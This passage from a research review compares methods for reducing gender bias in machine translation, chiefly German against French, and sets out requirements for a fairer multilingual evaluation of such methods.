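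1. A morphological analyser labels each word in the translated half of the training data as masculine, feminine, neuter or unknown.
2. A word-alignment program copies each label to the matching English word. In German data, "knife" gets a neuter label because "das Messer" is neuter.
3. The system trains on two copies of the data, one with these labels and one with every word labelled "unknown". Some random words in the labelled copy also get "unknown", so that the system can still translate when labels are missing.
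4. For a new sentence, a coreference program works out whom "he" or "she" refers to and labels that person masculine or feminine.

The labels in the training data show grammatical gender, while those on new sentences show a person's gender. Stafanovičs and colleagues accept this mismatch because the grammatical gender of a word for a person usually matches that person's gender.

The method could work better in German than in French because German also has a neuter label, so a larger share of its masculine and feminine labels should belong to people.

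Stafanovičs and colleagues also supplied the labels from WinoMT's answers to test how well the systems use correct information. The table includes a second Latvian system, which they trained on a larger private collection of text.

| Target language | Neuter nouns | Training pairs (millions) | No method | Automatic labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | yes | 64.1 | 66.7 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
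| French | no | 39.1 | 48.6 | 74.4 | 81.5 |
| Russian | yes | 25.0 | 32.3 | 51.4 | 55.9 |
| Latvian, larger data | no | 22.7 | 42.0 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| Latvian | no | 4.5 | 27.9 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Lithuanian | no | 3.6 | 38.0 | 47.2 | 52.8 |

Having a neuter gender doesn't explain the differences between these languages' results. German and Russian both have a neuter, but their scores are 33 points apart even with correct labels. Latvian has no neuter, yet Russian scores within a point of the larger Latvian system, which had a similar amount of training data.

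With correct labels, more data raised the Latvian score by 12.4 points. The amount of data doesn't explain the whole ranking, though, because the Lithuanian system had the least data and still scored 10 points higher than the smaller Latvian system. The scorer also lowers the Russian result because it often fails to identify the gender of Russian nouns.

Results from the 2020 translation competition show the same pattern. Kocmi and colleagues scored one company's systems at 78.7% in Czech, 75.9% in German, 68.2% in Polish and 43.2% in Russian. All four languages have a neuter gender. The Czech and Polish tests left out some difficult sentences, including those with "they", but that can't explain a 35-point range.

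The word labels also reversed the pattern of the 2022 experiment, in which German gained more from debiasing. With automatic labels, accuracy rose by 25.8 points in French and 14.8 in German. The French system had started 18 points lower, so it had more errors to correct, and it remained less accurate than the German system.

ΔS was similar in the two languages when the labels came from the same source. With correct labels, it was 2.8 in French and 1.7 in German. The mismatched figures in Fleisig and Fellbaum's footnote therefore exaggerate the difference.

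### Gender tags and the other person in the sentence

A method can raise WinoMT accuracy by giving both people in a sentence the pronoun's gender, because WinoMT checks only one of them.

Saunders and colleagues measure this spill-over with ΔL2, the change from the original system in how often the other person's gender matches the tested person's label. It should be close to 0.

The training sentences were of the same kinds as in the experiment with artificial neutral endings, but had only masculine and feminine forms. Each system then rescored the original translations. Systems that had learned to use tags were given the correct ones in the test sentences.

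| Training sentences | German accuracy | German ΔL2 | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.1 | – | 49.6 | – |
| "The trainer finished her work", no tag | 82.3 | 27.4 | 66.3 | 29.7 |
| The same sentence with a tag | 81.7 | 26.6 | 69.0 | 26.4 |
| Tag, with "the work" instead of "her work" | 84.1 | 24.2 | 70.9 | 13.2 |
| Two tagged people who "finished the work" | 77.4 | 1.1 | 80.6 | 0.3 |
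| Two tagged nouns and nothing else | 80.6 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 8.7 |

Training on sentences about one person caused a lot of spill-over in both languages. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the systems learned to apply the gender to the first person mentioned, who in WinoMT is usually not the person being tested. Training on sentences with two tagged people almost eliminated the spill-over.

German was 16 points more accurate than Spanish with untagged sentences, but 3 points less accurate with sentences that had two tagged people. Saunders and colleagues think the stronger German system may already have been trained on enough sentences with several people, so it learned less from the new examples.

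Correct tags are rarely available in practice. Tags added by a program matched the human labels in 84% of sentences. With these tags, the set with two tagged people gave 79.9% in German (ΔL2 of 3.7) and 77.7% in Spanish (ΔL2 of 6.4).

Fleisig and Fellbaum didn't measure spill-over, so some of their German gain could come from translations that make both people the same gender. There is no evidence on whether this happened more in German than in French.

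### Adding the previous sentence

Sometimes the only clue to a person's gender is in an earlier sentence. *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (Gete and Etchegoyhen, 2024) compares systems that translate each sentence alone with systems that also receive the previous sentence. It uses the same method for German and French, which makes it one of the few direct comparisons of the two languages.

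Each test item has a correct translation and a version with the wrong gender, and a system passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Unreadable French nouns therefore don't lower the scores.

| Percentage correct | German, alone | German, with context | French, alone | French, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 54.2 | 69.3 | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| Women in stereotypically female jobs | 17.3 | 56.0 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
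| Women in stereotypically male jobs | 18.0 | 40.0 | 8.7 | 30.9 |
| Men in stereotypically female jobs | 88.7 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 96.7 |
| Men in stereotypically male jobs | 97.3 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

The two languages started with similar scores and gained almost the same amount, 15.1 points in German and 15.8 in French. When the systems generated their own translations, French improved slightly more. The share of translations with the correct gender rose from 38.0% to 45.1% in German and from 43.0% to 53.4% in French.

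The results for stereotypes look remarkably like those of the 2022 experiment. From the four groups in the table, one can calculate a figure like ΔS by subtracting the average for people in counter-stereotypical jobs from the average for people in stereotypical ones:

German: 4.0 without context, 10.0 with context

French: 11.3 without context, 9.6 with context

With Fleisig and Fellbaum's gender direction, ΔS went from 1.5 to 7.3 in German and from 15.3 to 9.0 in French. In both studies, German showed little sign of stereotyping before debiasing and French showed much more, and debiasing brought their scores close together. The low German starting value in 2022 is therefore less likely to be a chance result of one training run.

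The evidence is thin, because each group in the context study seems to have only about 150 sentences, which gives each calculated figure a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. The French and German systems were also trained on different texts. A low ΔS is not typical of German, since the untreated German systems of Saunders and Byrne and of Stafanovičs and colleagues had values of 13.4 and 14.4.

Context can also make bias worse. Gete and Etchegoyhen translated parliamentary sentences from Basque into Spanish. When they included a previous sentence that gave no clue to gender, accuracy for women fell from 10% to 2%. Context from TED talks didn't have this effect, so the systems probably associated parliamentary language with men.

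### Debiasing when the gender is open

A good debiasing method should make a system more certain about gender when the sentence specifies it and less certain when it doesn't. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) tested whether this happens in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian with a method that removes a gender direction from the vectors of English occupation words in OPUS-MT.

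One example was "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair". The researchers drew 128 random translations of it from each system, before and after debiasing:

- **Spanish.** The number with a female mechanic rose from 43 to 55.
- **Ukrainian.** It rose from 72 to all 128.
- **French.** Some translations had a female mechanic, but debiasing didn't noticeably change how many.
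- **Russian.** The mechanic was always a man.

When "they" replaced "she", the Spanish, French and Russian translations were all masculine both before and after debiasing. The Ukrainian translations changed from all masculine to all feminine, although "they" justifies neither gender.

Debiasing had opposite effects in Ukrainian and Russian, although both languages have a neuter. The researchers suggest that the Ukrainian system was less stable because it had less training data. In Russian, some feminine job titles sound rude, so speakers often use the masculine for women.

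Debiasing barely changed accuracy over the full set of test sentences with "he" or "she". Accuracy rose by 0.2 points in Spanish, 0.5 in French and 0.8 in Ukrainian, and fell by 0.2 in Russian. The example exaggerates the differences between the languages.

One measure, how much the sampled translations of each sentence varied, did divide the languages by whether they have a neuter. Before debiasing, the Russian and Ukrainian translations varied more when the sentence left the gender open, as they should, while the French and Spanish ones varied less. But this also divides Slavic languages from Romance ones, and systems with lower translation quality from those with higher quality. The study didn't include German, which would have been a useful test.

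### Language models

Training for a purpose other than debiasing can also make large language models less biased. Manna and colleagues tested Llama 2 in Italian, then retested it after each of two further stages of training. Continued training on ordinary and translated text barely changed its accuracy, from 48.9% to 47.4%. Training it to follow translation instructions then raised accuracy to 58.6%.

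The instructions reduced the masculine default more than they reduced stereotyping. ΔS, which measures stereotyping, was 24.7 for Llama 2, 28.6 after the continued training and 26.2 after the instructions. Italian, like French, has two genders, so a French system might respond similarly. The experiment can't show whether a German system would, and newer models may behave differently.

*Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2023) compared French and German in multilingual BERT, though not in translation. The team debiased the model with text in one language and measured its preference for stereotypical sentences about gender, race and religion in another. German text reduced bias most in both German and French, while French text worked worst for both. Debiasing with French text often overshot, so that the model preferred counter-stereotypical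 sentences. Reusens and colleagues suspect that grammatical gender plays a part, but each of their three test samples had only 40 sentence pairs. *Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) found that debiasing with English text also reduced bias in other languages, but it didn't test French or German.

### Training data and feminine job titles

The number of feminine job titles in the training data seems to matter more than the number of words such as "she" or "woman". In the English half of Saunders and Byrne's Spanish data, masculine words were 1.1 times as common as feminine ones, compared with 2.4 times in their German data. Yet the Spanish system wrote 6.3 masculine forms for each feminine one, while the German system wrote 3.4. The Spanish data came from United Nations documents, where many of the feminine words were in phrases such as "violence against women" and few referred to women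 at work.

*Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2023) found that masculine job titles were almost ten times as common as feminine ones in a sample of one million German sentences. In German, Spanish and Hebrew, systems translated the more frequent titles more accurately.

Speakers seldom use some feminine titles. Kocmi and colleagues list 16 WinoMT nouns, including "mechanic" and "surgeon", whose Polish feminine forms are missing from a major dictionary. When these nouns referred to women, the systems got the gender right only 1.5% of the time. French has a milder version of this problem with nouns such as "médecin".

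Fleisig and Fellbaum used 100,000 sentence pairs in each language, so the amount of fine-tuning data can't explain why their results differ between French and German. The number of feminine titles in those sentences could explain it, but they don't report that number. T5 had also already learned to translate into both languages, from different texts for each.

### Word splitting

Translation models split long or rare words into several pieces, and feminine titles usually need more pieces than masculine ones. German often adds "-in" to the masculine, while Spanish often changes only the last vowel, as in "consejero" and "consejera" ("adviser"). If the extra pieces caused errors, German should be at a disadvantage to Spanish.

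Eluz and colleagues found more stereotyping where the two forms of a title differed more in their number of pieces. But rare words have more pieces, and among titles of similar frequency they found no significant effect of this difference in German, Spanish or Hebrew. They had only 45 to 67 pairs of titles in each language, so they could have missed a small effect.

They also fine-tuned a system on equal numbers of sentences such as "He is the doctor" and "She is the doctor". In one version, they added every tested job title to the system's vocabulary as a single piece:

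| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2 → 67.8 | 56.3 → 58.0 | 52.1 → 52.4 |
| ΔG | 9.6 → 1.1 | 16.4 → 14.0 | 12.3 → 10.4 |
| ΔS | 12.5 → 21.7 | 16.7 → 18.2 | 40.4 → 40.7 |

The balanced sentences produced most of the improvement in accuracy and ΔG, and the single pieces added little. German improved most, but its ΔS rose by 9.2 points, so the new feminine forms were used mainly for women in stereotypically female jobs. Debiasing with the gender direction had a similar side effect in German in 2022.

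Splitting words into pieces may matter more for methods that edit the vectors of individual words. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* reports the largest gain in German, where most occupation words are single pieces. But even there the method changed few translations. In a hand-checked setting, 184 of 1,584 translations changed, and about 60 of those changes corrected the person's gender. The Russian gain of 0.2 points amounts to about three sentences.

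### Starting points and chance

The table shows how many points of accuracy each method added in German and in French or Spanish. The figures come from WinoMT, except those for context, which come from a different test.

| Method | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, gender direction (Fleisig and Fellbaum) | 19.0 | 11.4 | – |
| Adversary, pronoun rule (Fleisig and Fellbaum) | 25.2 | 9.4 | – |
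| Marked pronouns and nouns (Yehudai and colleagues) | 10.8 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Automatic word labels (Stafanovičs and colleagues) | 14.8 | 25.8 | – |
| Previous sentence (Gete and Etchegoyhen) | 15.1 | 15.8 | – |
| 388 sentences (Saunders and Byrne) | 18.2 | – | 19.0 |
| Two tagged people (Saunders and colleagues) | 17.3 | – | 31.0 |
| Balanced sentences and new vocabulary (Eluz and colleagues) | 5.6 | – | 1.7 |

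German gained clearly more in four rows, clearly less in two and about the same in two. In both rows where it gained clearly less, the other language had started more than 10 points lower. But starting accuracy doesn't explain everything. Yehudai and colleagues' French system also started well below their German one but gained less, and Fleisig and Fellbaum's two systems started level.

The choice of test sentences can't explain gaps as large as the 8 and 16 points in the 2022 experiment. Random variation in training is harder to rule out, because most of the other studies also report only one score per system.

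## What a multilingual evaluation would need to include

Published comparisons of debiasing across languages lack repeated runs, among other things. The table lists eight requirements for a fair comparison and the fault each one corrects. Most of these requirements are met by at least one existing test, but no test meets all eight.

| Requirement | Fault it corrects |
|---|---|
| Separate counts of masculine, feminine, neutral and unreadable translations | WinoMT counts a correct translation as an error if its program can't read the gender |
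| Gains relative to the best reachable score | A language can show a small gain because its scores can't go much higher |
| Natural text and every word that agrees | WinoMT checks one noun in an artificial sentence |
| Sentences that leave gender open | Accuracy doesn't show what a system does without a cue |
| Source languages other than English | English shows gender mainly in pronouns, and WinoMT's stereotypes come from US data |
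| Human checks of effort and quality | Automatic scores can favour masculine translations |
| Matched training, repeated runs and error margins | Differences in data, or chance, can look like differences in grammar |
| Languages that differ in little except the neuter | French and German differ in many other ways |

### Separate counts for each outcome

Suppose two systems each translate 100 sentences about women into French, and both use feminine nouns for 60 of the women. The first system uses masculine nouns for the other 40. The second uses masculine nouns for 10 and, for the other 30, nouns such as "l'analyste", which are correct but show no gender. WinoMT scores both systems at 60%, although the first makes four times as many mistakes.

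An evaluation should report four outcomes for each language: masculine, feminine, neutral and unreadable. "Neutral" means that the program recognises the noun, but the phrase shows no gender. "Unreadable" means that the program can't find the noun or doesn't recognise it. The evaluation should count these outcomes separately for women, men and people of unspecified gender.

Kappl already distinguishes the four. The scoring program reads the article together with the noun and labels a word such as Spanish "estudiante" ("student") neutral rather than unknown.

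A checked list of occupation forms would settle most cases. For each English occupation, it would give the accepted nouns in the target language, the gender of each, and whether a reader needs the article to identify that gender. Troles and Schmid made such a list for German, and Kocmi and colleagues made lists for Czech and Polish. A French list would also have to record whether "le médecin" is acceptable for a woman. No list will contain every form a system invents, so a person would have to check the forms that are missing.

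A language model could help find the nouns. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* used Claude 4 Sonnet to extract each occupation and its article from Spanish and French translations. In a manual check of 100 sentences, 95.5% of the extractions were correct.

Counting translations with unreadable gender separately can also change the size of a measured improvement. Manna and colleagues found no readable gender in 9.4% of Llama 2's Italian translations and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. TowerInstruct's reported accuracy was 9.7 points higher than Llama 2's. Without the unreadable cases, Llama 2's accuracy was 54.0% and TowerInstruct's was 67.2%, a difference of 13.2 points.

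### Gains relative to the best reachable score

A gain of 10 points means more in a language where scores can rise by only 20 points than in one where they can rise by 40. Dividing the gain by the distance to the best reachable score corrects for this:

adjusted gain = (score after − score before) / (best reachable score − score before)

This calculation is possible because Stafanovičs and colleagues also scored each system with the correct gender labels supplied. The table uses that score as the highest achievable. The adjusted gains are for systems given labels from two coreference programs, AllenNLP and Hugging Face.

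| Target language | Neuter nouns | Raw gain, AllenNLP | Distance to supplied-gender score | Adjusted gain, AllenNLP | Adjusted gain, Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | yes | 14.8 | 22.3 | 66% | 49% |
| French | no | 25.8 | 32.9 | 78% | 58% |
| Russian | yes | 19.1 | 23.6 | 81% | 56% |
| Latvian | no | 11.4 | 14.8 | 77% | 72% |
| Latvian, larger data | no | 7.9 | 13.1 | 60% | 32% |
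| Lithuanian | no | 9.2 | 14.8 | 62% | 36% |

With AllenNLP, the raw gain in French was 1.7 times the German gain, but the adjusted gain was only 1.2 times as large. Much of the apparent French advantage therefore came from French's lower starting score. The adjusted gains also don't split the languages by whether they have a neuter gender. Russian and German both have one, but Russian has the highest adjusted gain and German has one of the lower ones.

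These percentages differ between the two Latvian systems by 17 points with AllenNLP and 40 with Hugging Face, even though the coreference programs use only the English text and so supply the same labels for every target language. A difference of 12 points between French and German is therefore weak evidence about grammar.

The supplied-gender score only approximates the true limit, because it is measured on one particular system, which can fail to apply a correct label or have not learned the feminine noun. For example, more training data raised the smaller Latvian system's score, so the original score was not a limit of the language.

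Scoring correct human translations would give a better estimate of the highest score a system could reach without adapting its translations to the scorer. If the scorer accepted 88% of them, that highest score would be about 88%. WinoMT has no human translations, so someone would have to commission them for a sample of the sentences.

In *MT-GenEval*, Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) ran a similar check with people instead of a scoring program. Two professional translators per language judged whether human translations had the right gender. They accepted 98.3% in French and 92.2% in German, so French had the higher limit, the reverse of the WinoMT result. But the French translators often disagreed (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the published French figure comes from the more lenient of the two. A limit measured this way depends on the judges as well as the language.

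The supplied-gender scores also allow a rough adjustment of the 2022 results. Taking 81.5% as the French limit and 89.0% as the German one gives these adjusted gains for Fleisig and Fellbaum's systems:

| Debiasing variant | French | German | German, if its limit is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction | 41% | 54% | 41% |
| Pronoun rule | 34% | 71% | 54% |

If both teams' scorers handle nouns in the same way, the true limits must be at least 81.5% and 89.0%, since systems have reached those scores. A higher French limit would make the French gains look smaller, so the last column shows the comparison most favourable to French. In that comparison, the gender direction worked equally well in both languages, so a difference in reachable scores could explain all of the German advantage with that variant. The pronoun rule still worked much better in German, so the difference could explain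 only part of the advantage there.

### Natural text and every word that agrees

MT-GenEval comes closest to meeting this requirement. Currey and colleagues took English sentences from Wikipedia, and professional translators translated them into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. In one part of the test, each sentence has a counterpart with the gender reversed. For example, a sentence about a girl taught by nuns has a counterpart about a boy taught by monks. In French, the pronoun changes from "elle" to "il" and the participle from "éduquée" to "éduqué".

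The scorer works in three steps:

1. It compares the two human translations and lists the words that appear only in the one with the wrong gender.
2. It marks a system's translation as wrong if it contains any of those words.
3. It counts a pair as correct only if both translations pass.

The score covers articles, participles and pronouns as well as nouns, and needs no word alignment or morphological analyser. It would catch a German translation that refers to "die Entwicklerin" as "er", which WinoMT counts as correct.

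However, the scorer recognises only the words in the human translations. If a system wrote the masculine "instruit" instead of "éduqué" for the girl, the scorer would miss the error. A translation that left the girl out would also pass. Currey and colleagues compared the scorer with human judgments on the other part of the test, where the gender cue is in an earlier sentence, and found F1 scores of 0.82 in German and 0.86 in French. They couldn't check the gender-reversed part this way because the human judges disagreed too often.

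The gender-reversed sentences never mention people of different genders, so they can't reveal a system that gives everyone in a sentence the same gender. An evaluation would still need some sentences with two people, such as those in WinoMT.

The reversed pairs can also show whether a translation gets worse in other ways when the person is a woman. Currey and colleagues found that three commercial systems had BLEU scores 12.3 to 13.0 points higher for masculine sentences than for feminine ones in German, and 9.2 to 11.0 points higher in French.

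Wrong gender forms account for only part of that gap. A German speaker looked at the sentences with the largest differences and found that most also differed in the quality of words unrelated to gender. For example, a system trained by Currey and colleagues translated "I wanted my father back" as "I wanted my father", which is close, but when the sentence had "mother" instead, the translation said that the speaker had taken care of her.

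Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, offer a more detailed way to mark up a translation. Their guidelines are for English and Italian, and they label individual words:

- In the English, an annotator numbers each person and marks every mention as feminine (F), masculine (M) or ambiguous (A).
- In the Italian, the annotator marks only words whose form shows gender, and gives them the number of the person they refer to.

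In "The director thanked her assistant", where "her" refers to the director, the director is F1 and the assistant, whose gender is open, is A2. If the Italian translation has "la direttrice" and "il suo assistente", the director is still F1, which is a match, and the assistant becomes M2. The masculine assistant is an acceptable translation, but it counts towards the system's pattern of choices for people whose gender is open.

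The guidelines would need a neuter label for German and a rule for cases such as "das Mädchen" followed by "sie". They would need fewer changes for French, because annotators could leave "l'analyste" unmarked. A second annotator would help in any language, since only one linguist labelled the Italian data.

### Sentences that leave gender open

Most bias in ordinary text may concern people whose gender the source doesn't specify. Rescigno and colleagues labelled sentences from TED talks, and 909 of the 1,559 English labels (58%) were ambiguous. They then examined Italian translations by TowerInstruct and an older model, mBART:

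| Change from English to Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous to masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous to feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Feminine to masculine (an error) | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine to feminine (an error) | 0 | 2 |

Both models rarely made outright errors, but when they gave a gender to someone whose gender was ambiguous, each chose the masculine more than 85% of the time. A test that contained only sentences with "he" or "she" would miss nearly all of these choices. The counts exclude nearly half of the people, because their annotations had no matching label in the other language.

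Manna and colleagues call a system's choice in such cases its "Prior Bias" and measure it with their version of WinoMT that uses only "they". The share of masculine forms among the readable translations was 85.3% for Llama 2, 85.6% after continued training, and 75.2% after training on translation instructions.

They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it writes the next one. The continued training raised the weight on the pronoun from 0.11 to 0.17 in the part of the model that responded most to "she", but the masculine share didn't fall. Changes inside a model can therefore leave its translations as biased as before. For the same reason, an adversary's failure to predict gender doesn't prove that a debiasing method has worked.

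The Prior Bias score leaves out translations that show no gender. A system that writes 90 masculine and 10 feminine forms therefore gets the same score, 90%, as one that writes 45 masculine, 5 feminine and 50 neutral forms. An evaluation should report the share of neutral translations next to the Prior Bias score. When the source leaves gender open, it should also accept a range of neutral answers, from "die Person" to a German noun with an asterisk.

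### Source languages other than English

An English source tests both whether the system can work out whom "she" refers to and whether it can write the right feminine form. A German source can test the second ability almost alone. In Kappl's example, Google Translate turned "die Managerin" ("the female manager") into the Spanish masculine "el gerente".

Translating Kappl's sentences and their English originals into French with the same systems on the same day would show how many errors come from misinterpreting the English pronoun and how many from generating the French.

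Kappl also replaced the US stereotypes with German ones. According to German labour statistics, 77% of people in senior management are men, so a sentence about a female manager is anti-stereotypical. For translation into French, ΔS ranged from −2.7 for SYSTRAN to 24.5 for Amazon Translate. Each half of the comparison has only 121 sentences, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. The test can therefore detect Amazon's stereotyping, but it can't distinguish SYSTRAN's score from DeepL's −2.3 or GPT-4o-mini's 1.3.

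A Basque source removes gender cues entirely, because even Basque pronouns don't show gender. This avoids the main drawback of "they", which a system may treat as a plural. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* adapts WinoMT to Basque in 1,827 sentences about 78 occupations. The set is smaller than the original because sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" are identical in Basque. The paper also changes details such as emergency numbers, currencies and units of measurement.

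They compared the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country, using a score that is 0 when the share of masculine forms equals the share of men in the job:

score = (share of masculine forms) / (share of men) − 1

Only 3.5% of housekeepers there are men. Housekeepers scored an average of 24.6 in French, which means that about 90% of the French translations were masculine, and 23.4 in Spanish, or about 85%.

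Across all occupations, the systems' choices matched employment figures only loosely, with correlations of at most 0.49 in Spanish (GPT-5) and 0.43 in French (Meta's NLLB). Most systems with a Spanish correlation above 0.35 had a lower one in French, so even two closely related target languages can give different results from the same source text.

### Human effort

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured how much work biased translations cause. They asked professional translators to correct Google Translate's output for MT-GenEval sentences that left a person's gender open. For each translation, one translator had to make that person a woman and another had to make them a man.

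| Target language | Time for 250 feminine versions | Time for 250 masculine versions | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| German | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |

The feminine versions took over four times as long as the masculine ones in German, but less than twice as long in Spanish. The feminine versions took almost exactly the same time in both languages, so the German ratio is higher because the masculine versions took less time, not because feminine German is harder to write. Savoldi and colleagues found that the German translators made fewer changes unrelated to gender, probably because they thought the German output was good. The extra minutes spent on the feminine versions are therefore a better comparison than the ratio. They were 102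 in German, 101 in Italian and about 60 in Spanish.

A different group of 14 people worked on each language, so part of the difference could come from how fast each group worked. The experiment also didn't include French. Its method would suit a comparison of French and German, since translators working into French have to correct participles and adjectives that stay the same in German.

A gender cue in the English reduced the extra work but didn't remove it. For Italian sentences with such a cue, the feminine versions took 2 hours 58 minutes and the masculine ones 2 hours 11 minutes.

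The extra work also costs money. Savoldi and colleagues estimated prices for about 5,600 words of Italian, averaged over three sets of sentences. If the price depends on the amount of editing, the feminine version costs €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30. If it depends only on the number of words, both cost €177.30, and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

Automatic measures barely predicted this effort. Across sentences, the gender gap in BLEU had a correlation of −0.19 with the gap in editing and −0.18 with the gap in time. A strong link would give a value near −1, since a higher BLEU score should mean less work. A debiasing method could therefore improve an automatic score without saving anyone much time.

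### Quality scores that favour one gender

Debiasing studies usually check that general translation quality hasn't fallen. Fleisig and Fellbaum used BLEU for this. Many developers now use quality estimation instead. A trained model rates each translation without comparing it with a human one, and these ratings can themselves be biased.

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 of these rating systems on MT-GenEval's eight languages. It used human translations that differed only in gender, so an unbiased system should rate both versions equally when the English leaves gender open. Most systems rated the masculine version higher. In German, Spanish and Italian, most also rated gendered translations above neutral ones.

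When the English sentence did specify gender, most of the rating systems gave the wrong version a higher score more often for women than for men. One widely used system, CometKiwi 22, made 1.7 times as many of these errors for women as for men.

*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for each language. The table shows the rating of feminine translations divided by the rating of masculine ones, where 1 means equal treatment.

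| Rating system | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.978 | 0.994 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.903 | 0.991 |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.971 | 0.991 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.966 | 0.975 |

All five penalised feminine forms more in French than in German. If a debiasing method produced equally good feminine forms in both languages, these ratings would suggest that it had harmed the French translations more. However, the French and German ratings may be based on different sentences, because one of the two test sets that Jang and colleagues used includes French but not German.

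The preference for masculine forms also affects which translations developers keep. When Zaranis and colleagues applied a typical quality threshold to Italian translations, 75% of the masculine versions passed but only 63% of the feminine ones did, although they were equally good. Training data filtered this way would contain fewer feminine forms.

A rating system can also seem fair because its ratings don't respond to gender, even when the gender is wrong. Mistral 7B gave almost equal ratings to feminine and masculine translations, but when an earlier sentence specified the gender, it gave the right and wrong versions the same rating in 85% of cases. Similarly, a translation system can have a low ΔS because it translates nearly everyone as masculine. An evaluation that checks for equal treatment therefore also needs to check that the rating system gives lower ratings to translations with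 the wrong gender.

Jang and colleagues propose a correction in which a language model writes feminine, masculine and neutral versions of a translation, and an ordinary rating system scores each one. The more these scores differ without good reason, the more weight the final rating gives to the language model's evaluation.

The correction raised CometKiwi 22's ratio from 0.9783 to 0.9857 in French and from 0.9937 to 0.9993 in German. The raw gain was larger in French, but the gain as a share of the distance to 1 was larger in German, at 89% compared with 34% in French.

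People should still judge a sample of the translations, rating feminine and masculine versions of the same sentences without knowing which system produced them. The results should include how often the judges agreed.

### Whether language-specific tests remain comparable

Tailoring the evaluation to each language could make languages harder to compare. If the French test has its own word list, stereotypes and reachable score, a difference between its results and the German ones may come from those choices. WinoMT uses the same English sentences for every language, and Currey and colleagues list how easily it extends to new languages as an advantage.

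Using the same sentences and formula doesn't make the scores comparable, because WinoMT's scorer fails far more often on French translations than on German ones. Its tools already differ by language, so a multilingual evaluation would need to measure those differences.

The objection is stronger for stereotypes. If editors are mostly women in one country and mostly men in another, "she" is stereotypical in one test and counter-stereotypical in the other, so the two ΔS values measure different things. The best solution is to report ΔS twice. One value would cover only occupations with the same majority gender in every country, to allow comparisons between languages. The other would use each country's own statistics, to show how the system treats people there.

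All languages would use the same source sentences, the same four outcomes and the same formula for adjusted gains. Each language would have its own list of accepted forms, which native speakers would check against a sample of real translations. The error rate from that check would be reported with the score.

### Matched training, repeated runs and error margins

Currey and colleagues' own systems show why the training has to match. They added each system's own translations, filtered by gender, to its training text, then tested the system on the gender-reversed pairs. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 72.0% in French and from 79.7% to 87.0% in Russian, but fell from 71.0% to 70.3% in German.

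These results don't show whether the language or the type of text caused the difference between French and German, because the French and Russian systems were trained on film subtitles and the German one on the training data of a news translation competition. Taken alone, they look like the reverse of the 2022 result, with debiasing working in French and failing in German. When Currey and colleagues also trained the systems on text with preceding sentences, scores rose to almost the same level, 76.0% in German and 75.3% in French.

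A multilingual evaluation would need to train the same model in each language on the same number of translations of the same English sentences, with the same number of passes through the data. The baseline should be trained the same way, except for the debiasing. In the 2022 experiments, the number of passes varied, and pronoun masking may have too.

Error margins matter more as the number of comparisons grows. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* also compares the quality of translations into Basque from masculine and feminine versions of the same sentences. Of the 60 comparisons in its main results, five were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. Three of the five favoured masculine sentences and two favoured feminine, so there is little sign of a general effect. A study with several languages, methods and measures should name its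 main comparison in advance.

### A design that could test the neuter

Comparing more languages would help show whether a neuter gender matters only if the languages with a neuter didn't also differ from the rest in other ways. Of MT-GenEval's eight languages, only German and Russian have a neuter, and they differ from the other six in many other ways. Hindi, which has two genders, and its relative Marathi, which has three, would make a better pair, but MT-GenEval doesn't include Marathi.

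A more direct test would alter the German training corpus. Researchers could make half of the neuter nouns for things masculine and the other half feminine, and leave everything else the same, including the occupation nouns. "Das Messer" ("the knife") might become "der Messer", with "er" as its pronoun. Saunders and colleagues have already trained translation systems on invented German articles and endings, so models can learn such forms.

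The experiment would need five versions of the training text, all translations of the same English sentences:

- ordinary German
- German without neuter nouns
- German in which as many nouns change gender but all three genders remain, to show whether the artificial changes have an effect of their own
- ordinary French
- French with an invented neuter for a third of its nouns for things

All versions would leave out sentences with neuter nouns for people, such as "das Mädchen". The researchers would train a small model from scratch for each version, since T5 had already learned real German before the 2022 experiment. They would then compare a baseline, the gender direction and the pronoun rule. They should test the pronoun rule with English pronouns and with the translation's pronouns, because the neuter could directly affect labels based on the translation.

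The main result would be the difference between two differences. If P is accuracy with the pronoun rule and G is accuracy with the gender direction, then:

D = (P − G) in ordinary German − (P − G) in German without neuter nouns

In 2022, P − G was 6.2 points in German and −2.0 in French, a difference of 8.2. D should be about 8 if the neuter caused all of that difference, and about 0 if it had no effect. Doing the same subtraction with each variant's gain over the baseline would test whether the neuter also explains why debiasing helped German more.

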